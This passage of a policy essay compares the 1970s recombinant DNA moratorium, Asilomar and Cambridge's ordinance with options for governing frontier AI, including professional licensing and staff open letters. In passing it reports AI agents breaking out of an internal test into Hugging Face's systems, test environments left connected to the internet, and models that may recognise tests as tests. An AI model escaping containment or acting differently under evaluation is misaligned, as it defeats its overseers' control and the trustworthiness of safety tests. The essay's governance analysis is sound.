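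After a 1973 conference raised the alarm more widely, the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee. By then he no longer saw the danger as hypothetical. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists requesting plasmids planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up.

The committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself. For a much larger group of experiments, which joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the committee asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully.

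The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. So they wanted a government agency to take over from the start, and the pause gave it time to do so.

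### Why scientists complied

The letter had no legal force, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, writes more cautiously that scientists kept to it as far as anyone can know. The letter set up no inspections or system for reporting breaches, so the evidence for compliance is mainly that no breach came to light.

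That evidence is reasonably good for open academic science. The field was small, and its leading figures had signed. A newcomer usually needed enzymes or plasmids from somebody who knew about the pause, and one commercial supplier told buyers, in a notice enclosed with its enzymes, that it had sold them on the understanding that they would not be used for the deferred experiments. Academic scientists also gain little from results they cannot publish, and publication would have exposed the breach. Many of them depended on the same few public funders. In Britain the Medical Research Council went further and in effect banned the experiments, a year after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people.

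The evidence does not cover secret work. During the 1970s the Soviet Union built up a hidden biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, which later genetically engineered disease-causing organisms. The people running it had no reason to fear professional disapproval or the loss of a grant.

### The Asilomar meeting

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, experts on its hazards, and people the session chairmen had chosen. The National Cancer Institute, which is part of NIH, and the National Science Foundation paid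 for the meeting with public money.

Few participants came from outside science. Peterson counts four lawyers, and Sundaram counts one bioethicist. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, wanted the public to have a say in whether the research should happen at all. The organisers invited one of its members, the Harvard microbiologist Jonathan Beckwith, who could not come. He suggested a junior colleague from the group, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists. Journalists could attend only if they stayed to the end and sent nothing to their editors before then.

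The participants argued fiercely. Some feared that calling any experiment hazardous would turn the pause into a permanent ban, while others feared that governments would impose a ban if scientists seemed complacent. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it, so that participants no longer had to vote for or against the whole field.

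The scheme in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) had four classes:

| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
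| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or from warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
| High | Making a dangerous microbe resistant to useful antibiotics | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, bacteria tested for their inability to spread |

Beyond these classes, the participants agreed to keep deferring experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes, and any work in more than ten litres of culture that could make harmful products. They accepted that their first risk estimates would be partly intuitive, and they expected to revise them.

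Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, had proposed the weakened bacteria, which would be bred so that they could not survive outside a laboratory. An accident would then do less harm, even if somebody forgot a rule. AI developers would similarly like a model that stops working if it leaves its test environment, but nobody has shown how to build one that does so reliably.

The organisers were reluctant to hold votes they might lose, but Brenner forced them to. Participants voted by show of hands, and an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions. They never discussed a section of the draft on monitoring compliance, so they did not agree on who would check that researchers took those precautions. Berg and colleagues left the section out of the published statement, partly because it applied mainly to American institutions, and attached a possible model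 for monitoring to their own report.

### Rules backed by research grants

NIH published its guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after the Asilomar meeting. They took effect immediately in its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 recipients in all, according to its press release (NIH 1976). The guidelines were stricter than the recommendations they replaced and temporarily prohibited some experiments.

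NIH's rules were strict partly because of pressure from other scientists. In the summer of 1975, NIH's expert committee drafted rules that many readers thought weaker than Asilomar's. Berg objected, 48 biologists signed a letter of protest, and the committee tightened the draft. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, also put the rules before a panel that included a judge, two ethicists and two students, because he thought the public had to have a say.

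NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, but it could withhold funding from a laboratory that broke its guidelines. Other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines for the research they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but a company using its own money could still ignore them. The government later narrowed that gap by having the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines.

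Enforcement depended heavily on university committees because NIH had too few staff to monitor laboratories itself. In 1977 *Science* reported that a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, had used a plasmid before NIH certified it. The group had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public learned of the breach only months later. The breach occurred even though the rules were written down and backed by a funder, so the lack of known violations during the earlier voluntary pause may partly reflect how little anyone checked.

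By the end of the 1970s the worst fears looked unfounded. Scientists at workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that researchers were unlikely to create "super pathogens" by accident, and NIH moved many experiments into lower risk classes. The pause and the guidelines clearly changed what scientists did, but it is much less clear that they prevented a disaster, since the research might not have caused one anyway.

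### Cambridge halts the research

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at the P3 level, the third of NIH's four levels of physical containment. Some of Harvard's biologists objected, and a local newspaper had reported the story. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, disliked Harvard and warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of the laboratory.

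At a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It later extended the moratorium by three months. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on whether P3 research might harm public health.

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents from different parts of the city. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because it would have spent its time fighting over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of biologists because experts were divided and he doubted that he could find any without a settled view. The members he chose included a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who served on a hospital's board,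 a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The city's health commissioner took the chair at the start. The members were "lay" in the sense that they did not do genetic research, but some of them knew a good deal about health.

The board met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, according to a June 2026 Cambridge Day article marking the dispute's fiftieth anniversary. Members read the NIH guidelines and heard scientists argue both sides. They could also request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees, and hire consultants with the city manager's approval. In December they agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the NIH rules, with extra conditions.

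George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board in The Harvard Crimson. Their praise is good evidence that the members understood the dispute, although it cannot establish that they got the science right. The members had to decide what precautions would make an uncertain risk acceptable to the people living near it, a question on which geneticists have no special authority. They did not need to settle how likely a new disease was.

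### What the ordinance added

The council passed the ordinance on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. Vellucci voted for it, although he had fought for a ban. Most importantly, the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required every recombinant DNA experiment in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for it. NIH lacked the legal power to impose that requirement nationally.

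The ordinance also added safeguards of its own:

- P3 experiments had to use bacteria that NIH had certified as weakened, to at least its second level of biological containment (EK2). Cambridge prohibited anything that NIH considered more hazardous than this combination.
- Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train everyone who worked there, and test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics.
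- Institutions had to try to detect whether experimental bacteria were surviving in their workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a laboratory technician and a community representative, whom the city's health board would approve.
- A new city committee would review every research proposal and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

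If NIH later relaxed its classification of an experiment, the city committee still had to approve the work at the lower level, so weaker federal rules did not automatically weaken the city's.

The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* calls the ordinance the nation's first law on recombinant DNA research. Cambridge Day reports that eight other cities and two states followed. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reports that the council revived the review board that year, when companies wanted to manufacture with the technique. The city later regulated companies as well, and 130 biotechnology firms now hold permits there. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks the settled rules helped attract them. Harvard and MIT probably attracted them more, but the rules did not drive the industry away.

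Cambridge had a stronger claim to legitimacy than Asilomar because voters could remove its councillors and residents had spoken at its hearings. But it was less able to coordinate scientists, since anyone who disliked its rules could work across the river in Boston. Escaped microbes could also have spread beyond the city. The ordinance suited a risk that would affect laboratory staff and their neighbours first.

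### Was the question too narrow?

Critics complained that the scientists at Asilomar asked how to do the research safely but not whether to do it or what it was for. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, wrote that they defined the issue "as a technical problem to be solved by technical means". The organisers left biological warfare and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* raised a question that laboratory containment could not settle, which was who would decide when a human difference became a genetic "defect".

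The critics also suspected that the scientists were trying to avoid government regulation, and there was some evidence for this. Participants at Asilomar openly worried that governments would step in if scientists did not act. When members of Congress later introduced several bills to regulate the research, scientists lobbied to keep oversight with NIH. None of the bills passed, partly because of this lobbying and partly because of disagreements within Congress.

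Defenders of Asilomar can reply that the meeting could answer a narrower question. Participants would not have settled the ethics of altering human beings in four days, and researchers would probably not have kept their experiments on hold until someone did. Guidelines were also easier to correct than a statute, because NIH could relax them without waiting for Congress when the hazards turned out to be smaller than feared. The scientists' protest against NIH's weaker draft also suggests that a wish to avoid legislation does not make a safety rule ineffective.

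The reply is a better justification for Asilomar's technical agenda than for its choice of participants. A year later, Cambridge let outsiders judge the same technical risk, and they proposed workable safeguards that the scientists had not adopted. Lobbying against legislation also had the drawback of leaving private companies outside any binding national rule on the research.

### Mirror life

A more recent warning concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, viruses that attack bacteria and many antibiotics work by fitting the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to stop it.

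In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the dangers. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large federal grant for mirror cell research.

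The subject came up again in February 2025, when about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting. This time the organisers put biological weapons, synthetic cells and the use of AI in biology on the agenda. Further meetings on mirror life followed in Paris and Manchester. By then, the biologist John Glass could say in *Nature* that "pretty much everyone" agreed that creating mirror life would be a bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

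There is agreement on the aim but not on the rules. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, and most scientists want that work to continue, but some of it could also make a mirror cell easier to create. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which to monitor. Proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and refusing to fund attempts to make a mirror organism. The Russian-language news site kz24.news, in *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also issued a warning in 2026, that RAND proposed a strategy in July to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and that specialists met again in Singapore in September.

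The Mint opinion column *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* said in May 2026 that the moratorium had held. It has been easy to keep so far, because nobody has yet had to refrain from a step that was within reach, as the geneticists did in 1974. The 2024 warning put a mirror bacterium at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years. The mirror-life scientists did act earlier, though, before companies had invested in the goal and while changing course was still easy.

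### How AI differs

AI researchers have deliberately borrowed from the geneticists. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for beneficial AI. The principles covered research, ethics and long-term risks, but included no request to defer a particular experiment. The 1974 letter could be specific because a biologist could tell from a research plan whether an experiment fell into a deferred category. AI researchers have no equally clear line, since a dangerous ability may become apparent only after a model has been trained.

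At the frontier, AI has fewer organisations to bring together than genetics had laboratories in 1974. The Mint column, which argues that the mirror-life community was small enough to coordinate, is therefore only partly right to imply that the AI community is too large. Frontier companies are hard to coordinate because they compete with each other and answer to investors. An AI engineer cannot stop her employer's work the way a scientist in 1974 could stop her own experiment, which is one reason some staff at AI companies have called for an industry-wide slowdown. Size is a problem behind the frontier, where many other developers can copy older methods or modify openly released models.

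A pause would also be harder on AI developers than it was on the geneticists. Under the 1974 letter, scientists deferred two types of experiment and continued the rest of molecular biology. They waited about seven months until Asilomar, or nearly two years if they held off until the NIH guidelines. They lost time and had to upgrade their laboratories, but they kept their salaries and could work on something else. A frontier developer that stopped training stronger models would be deferring its main product. The geneticists also had a way to end their pause, because Asilomar gave them containment measures under which to resume. Containment for AI is less dependable, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

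Other scientists had a fair chance of noticing a breach in 1974 because researchers shared materials and published their results. Frontier developers train models on their own computers and keep many of their methods secret, so a breach would be harder to notice. The closest parallel to the enzyme supplier would be a company that sells advanced chips or rents out computing power, which could ask customers what they were training and refuse some of them. But it would have to turn away its largest customers, and it could more easily see how much computing power they used than what they were making with it.

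Money may be the largest difference between recombinant DNA research and frontier AI. According to the Asilomar statement, recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, though they were expected. Commercial interest grew quickly afterwards. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and by November 1977 NIH was analysing how to handle patents on the technique. If the same scientists had called for a pause five years later, some of them would have been asking their own investors to accept it. Frontier AI developers already have investors, and they do not depend on research grants that a public agency could withdraw. A binding pause would need another means of enforcement, such as a law that covers privately funded work, which is what Cambridge used.

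## Computing's professional bodies and the staff of AI companies

Unlike doctors, the several thousand engineers and researchers on whom frontier developers depend could in principle stop dangerous AI work by refusing to do it. Computing's best-known professional bodies are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American society with members worldwide; the IEEE, an international society of electrical and electronics engineers; and the British Computer Society (BCS), which now calls itself the Chartered Institute for IT. But engineers don't need to join any of these bodies or hold a licence to work at a frontier developer. Staff who wanted to change their employers' conduct have mostly relied on petitions, resignations and public warnings.

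### Why software engineers need no licence

American states license engineers whose mistakes could injure the public, such as those who design bridges. In Texas, a 1937 law reserved the title "engineer" for people with a licence. By the 1990s many Texans without a licence were calling themselves software engineers, and the state's engineering board worried that the restriction would burden business. In June 1998 the board recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering and set criteria for licensing software engineers.

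The board also defended licensing on safety grounds. Its representatives told an ACM panel that they wanted to license software engineers "to assure the public safety", according to *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column explaining ACM's position. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* recalled four years later that the board had expected licensing to improve programmers' education and the way they worked, though the paper's writers had been sceptical. Some software engineers supported the board because they thought states would license their occupation whether or not they helped, and that by helping they could keep the rules sensible. This worked to some extent in Texas, where the board had first seen software engineering as a part of electrical engineering and a committee of practitioners helped it write criteria that suited the field better.

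ACM's governing council, however, opposed licensing as "premature" in May 1999. In June 2000 ACM left a committee it ran with the IEEE Computer Society, because the committee had become too closely associated with licensing. White and Simons (2002), in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*, gave two main reasons for opposing it. Candidates would have to pass a general engineering examination with questions on fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with programming. The public would also take a licence as a guarantee that its holder could produce reliable software every time, and nobody knew how to guarantee that. Programmers had nothing comparable to the building code that an engineer can check a design against before approving a building.

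The column added that the Texas scheme covered consultants but not engineers employed by the companies that made safety-critical systems. It also suggested that organisations that depended on licensing fees might see programmers as a source of growth, since fewer people were entering the older branches of engineering.

ACM's point about false assurance is weaker than its point about coverage. A medical licence does not guarantee a cure, but it sets a minimum standard and lets a board remove dishonest or careless doctors. A software licence could have done the same even if nobody knew how to write perfect programs. The point about coverage is stronger because a licence that company employees do not need can do little about what companies make.

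Opponents in Texas had warned that companies would leave the state, but by 2002 there was no sign that they had. Few engineers took up the licence. In May 2002 the board listed 44 licensed software engineers, although it let people with at least 12 years' experience skip the examinations. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), two parts of the IEEE and the Texas board later developed a national examination, which was introduced in 2013, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 81 people took it in five annual sittings. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which ran it, reviews any examination that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and withdrew this one after April 2019. Its failure does not show whether licensing would have made software safer, because most employers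 did not ask for the licence and the law did not make them.

### What a computing society can do to its members

ACM's code is demanding as written. Members must take extraordinary care to identify the risks of machine learning systems. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, members must reassess them often while the system is in use, or not deploy it. A strict reader could conclude that some ACM members at frontier developers break the code every time their company releases a model.

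Under the ACM enforcement procedures in force in 2022, anyone could complain about a member, normally within 180 days of the conduct. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and included bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM's journals. If a member contested a penalty before the full council, three quarters of all council members had to vote for the penalty. ACM's officers could decline a complaint if another organisation had a greater interest in the matter, or if the matter was the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. That exception would probably cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which the victim reported to law enforcement within days.

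ACM rarely uses the code against anyone. In the years after the code's 2018 revision, ACM received five to ten complaints a year under it, of which only two to five were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM also received roughly 100 complaints a year about its publications, of which about 35 were actionable. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* describes a steady rise in publication cases since 2017. ACM's discipline therefore falls mostly on people who publish in its journals or attend its conferences. A publishing ban, which can ruin an academic's career, has little effect on an engineer whose employer keeps her methods secret.

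The IEEE's penalties are similar. Its *Member Conduct Committee* lists outcomes ranging from education to suspension or termination of membership. In a notice in IEEE Spectrum (2023), the IEEE told members that its board had suspended a senior member for five years under the part of its code on how members treat other people. Comparable yearly totals for the IEEE and BCS do not appear to be public.

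An engineer worried about her own company gets little help from the IEEE. IEEE states in the guidance for its reporting line that it accepts reports only about its own business and activities. It will not review a report about a member's employer, and it advises members with such concerns to find their own lawyer or consult the employer. Around 1998, however, its board voted to support Salvador Castro, an engineer who had gone to court after raising a defect in an infant respirator. Years later, a volunteer who had worked on that case learned that the ethics committee was not allowed to give members advice or support, and he organised a campaign to reverse the rule. *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki, recounts the campaign.

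BCS can expel a member who breaks its code of conduct (BCS, 2022). It can also take away chartered status, a mark of competence that it awards under a royal charter. In 2024 it promised to take chartered status away from any member found in breach of the code at the end of the public inquiry into Horizon (UKAuthority). Horizon was the accounting system whose errors led the British Post Office to prosecute hundreds of innocent branch managers. Losing chartered status over such a scandal would be a public disgrace, but British employers are allowed to hire programmers who don't have it.

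### Does a code change what developers do?

A code might still influence members who never face a complaint. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), with 63 students on a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, most of them from questions developers had posted online, and for each chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

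Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 chose to build the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

The experiment measured only what the code added to a general appeal, because both groups had heard that ethics mattered at the company. It had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small effect. It recorded what people said they would do, with no manager or deadline influencing their answers. A code may also help by giving an engineer something to cite when she refuses an order, which a questionnaire cannot detect. Earlier experiments in other occupations had mixed results, and several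 found fewer unethical choices among people who had seen a code.

More encouragingly, McNamara and colleagues found that none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had chosen to build the cheating software. The researchers suggested that well-known cases might influence developers more than principles do. That is plausible, but students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways. In the university's announcement (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill called it admirable of ACM to keep its code up to date, and asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

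There seems to be no later randomised test of the ACM code, but newer research suggests why the code might have had no effect. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) cites studies in which such frameworks often lacked guidance that developers could act on. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), based on interviews with seven practitioners and a survey of 51, found that AI teams had too few practical instructions for applying ethical guidelines in their daily work. Both papers rely on practitioners' opinions, so they are weaker evidence of the codes' effects than of practitioners' frustration with them.

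Developers have meanwhile begun to write ethical rules for machines. Many now use coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software, and control them through files of standing instructions. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) classified the ethical instructions in such files under Australia's AI ethics principles. Nobody has yet shown that these instructions change what the agents do, and the study proposes benchmarks to test this. These tests would be easier to run than the 2018 experiment, because researchers can give an agent the same task thousands of times, with and without an instruction.

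### What IEEE standards and certificates cover

The IEEE has influenced what companies build mainly through its technical standards. The best known defines Wi-Fi, and manufacturers follow it because otherwise their devices wouldn't connect to other companies' devices. Companies have no such reason to follow the IEEE's ethical standards for AI, since a chatbot works equally well whether or not its designers followed them.

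In October 2026 the IEEE Standards Association announced the first product certified under the Responsible AI for Children programme, a Greek educational platform called d-AI-logue that teaches pupils through guided questions. The programme combines IEEE 7000, which sets out a process for considering ethical values while designing a system, with IEEE 2089, which covers digital services for children. Accredited assessors test a finished product, such as a smart toy or a learning app, and its maker has to keep demonstrating compliance as the product changes.

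A school choosing software could reasonably rely on that certificate. It is of little use against existential risk, because certification is voluntary and the assessors examine a product made for a particular use. No product certificate would have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some IEEE standards are more relevant to that risk, including one from 2024 on fail-safe design for autonomous systems. Frontier developers could adopt it, but no computing society can make them.

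### Rules for professionals who use AI

Licensing boards are more active on AI than the computing societies, but they regulate people who use AI rather than those who build it. In New Jersey, bill A4731 would require the state's Division of Consumer Affairs to write a model policy on generative AI within six months of enactment. Each licensing board under the division would then have about nine months to adopt a version for its own occupation. The policy would cover doctors, engineers, accountants, pharmacists and many others. Legislators introduced the bill in March 2026, and by October, according to Mondaq, it was waiting in its third committee and neither chamber had passed it. The bill does not define an offence or set a penalty, so boards could punish similar conduct very differently.

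Rules for lawyers are more specific. From January 2027, a California law will require lawyers to verify and correct material they prepare with AI. In Florida, everyone who signs a court filing must now confirm that the legal authorities it cites exist, after AI tools generated fake ones.

Architecture is the clearest example of how such rules work. A licensed architect puts her seal on a set of drawings to attest that she had what the law calls responsible control over them. The Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that cites a fire-safety provision that is not in the local building code. If the architect seals the drawings without checking, she is responsible for the mistake and could lose her licence. Professional bodies for American architects and engineers have published guidance that says the same, but they have not agreed on a single binding method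 for checking AI's work. In Britain, a working group of the Engineering Council, which sets standards for the country's registered engineers, advised against naming AI in those standards because the technology changes too fast. It preferred to put the detail in commentary and guidance.

These rules have force because the user already holds a licence that a public authority can take away. The people who trained the architect's AI model have no such licence, and her board has no authority over them. Her caution may still affect them indirectly. Insurers have begun to ask design firms how they check AI's work, so firms have a reason to prefer tools whose output is easy to check, and developers who want those customers may make their tools easier to check. But this commercial pressure concerns the reliability of products on sale, and it gives nobody a say over what a developer trains or tests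 internally.

### Could developers be licensed too?

Of the three societies, BCS has gone furthest in calling for rules on the people who build AI. In a 2024 paper, it recommended that every technologist in a high-stakes AI role be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence and ethics, as DIGIT reported. Before that year's general election, it called for a system in which unethical AI practitioners could be "struck off" like doctors or solicitors, according to Business Biscuit's *Strike off unethical tech bosses, professional body urges next government*. More recently, BCS has asked the government to require registration, ideally with chartered status. It also wants large organisations to publish their policies on the ethical use of technology, so that executives share the responsibility.

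BCS's *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community* cites a 2025 YouGov poll in which the public overwhelmingly expected people working in AI to be registered and accountable. Registering them would also bring BCS members and fees, the same conflict of interest that ACM suspected in the engineering bodies of the 1990s. BCS may still be right, but the conflict is a reason for someone else to decide who needs a licence.

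The phrase "high-stakes AI role" could cover a hospital manager who buys diagnostic software as well as an engineer training a frontier model. A law meant to prevent extinction would need to cover only the engineer, and legislators would have to define that work, perhaps by the computing power it uses. They would also have to decide what to do about executives, who may make the most dangerous decisions without writing any code. A British law could cover Google DeepMind's staff in London but not the larger frontier staff in California. In the United States, states rather than Congress pass licensing laws, so California could license its own AI developers. This would be action below national government, with the state legislature providing the legal force that a professional body lacks.

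An engineer struck off a professional register could still work on AI. If the law protected only a title, she could keep her job under a different one. If it required a licence to practise, she could move to a country without that requirement, or work with openly released models where no employer would check. Her old company would give her project to a colleague. The best argument for a licence is that an engineer who could lose her career over a reckless test has a strong reason to refuse to run it, and so does every licensed colleague whom the company might ask instead.

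ACM's old objection would be harder for examiners to answer here, because nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is safe. But they could test narrower, ordinary technical skills, such as keeping a test environment cut off from the internet, which went wrong in Anthropic's incidents. A board could also punish an engineer for concealing an incident without settling any scientific question about the model.

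AI has also begun to do much of the programming. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure is self-reported, and lines of code are a rough measure of who did the work. Still, a licence to write code would control less and less of what a developer makes.

Legislators could deal with this by copying the architect's seal. A licensed engineer would have to approve each large training run, high-risk test or release, whether people or AI had written the code. This is probably the strongest version of the proposal, since it applies to a few important decisions and makes a named person responsible for each. But an engineer approving a frontier model would have no equivalent of the building code in which an architect can look up a fire rating. She would also depend on tests that the model might recognise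 as tests, and on code that she could not read in full. If her approval became a formality, investigators would mainly use it to decide whom to blame afterwards. Legislators could instead license independent auditors, as California has begun to do in a voluntary form, so that the company's own employee would not have to judge its work.

### Refusing, resigning and speaking out

Staff at technology companies have sometimes changed their employers' conduct without the help of a professional body. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

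OpenAI's staff showed much greater power in November 2023, after the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A frontier developer cannot easily survive losing nearly all its staff. But these employees were defending their chief executive against a board that had a legal duty to put humanity's interests first, and many held a financial stake in the company. They would be harder to unite behind a demand that lowered the value of their shares.

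People who resign over safety usually do so alone. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, left in 2024 and complained publicly that safety had come second to new products. Such departures attract attention because the person gives up something valuable, but they also leave the company with one fewer employee who shares the concern.

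One resignation did produce a specific change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose valuable shares as a result. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped using them and released most former employees from theirs, which made it easier for others to speak.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked the companies in an open letter not to enforce bans on criticism about risk, and to support a culture in which staff could raise concerns openly. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. They wrote that without effective government oversight of the companies, staff were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", but that confidentiality agreements kept staff silent. They also wanted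 protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI staff is legal. California partly closed this gap with a law that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of frontier developers who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. The new protection covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem in another team may have to rely on the ordinary rules.

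The Volkswagen case shows why staff need somewhere outside the company to report problems. As McNamara and colleagues recount, engineers objected to their managers about the cheating software but did not take their concerns to the authorities. If OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public, as California's lawsuit alleges, some employees presumably knew about them. An employee protected from retaliation could have told the state much sooner, although a regulator would still have to investigate and decide what to do.

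### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest collective action by AI staff so far came on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their employers believed they might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an amount nobody can predict. They argued that society might therefore need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026) to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight.

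They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown; Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the aim as having the tools ready in case one became necessary. The request was smaller than the moratorium Federspiel and colleagues called for in 2023, and that probably helped it attract more support inside the companies.

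On the first day, the list had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, two of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Both companies then endorsed the statement, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely. He called the statement the most important open letter in years and took hope from so many insiders being willing to sign it.

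Management's support makes the statement harder to interpret. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, so the statement was not a revolt by staff against their employers. A cynic would add that a company gives up nothing by endorsing a future slowdown until a government arranges one, and that leading companies might welcome rules that hold back their competitors. But executives who have publicly asked for these tools will find it more awkward to lobby against them later. Almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some of them did not feel safe publicly signing even a moderate statement.

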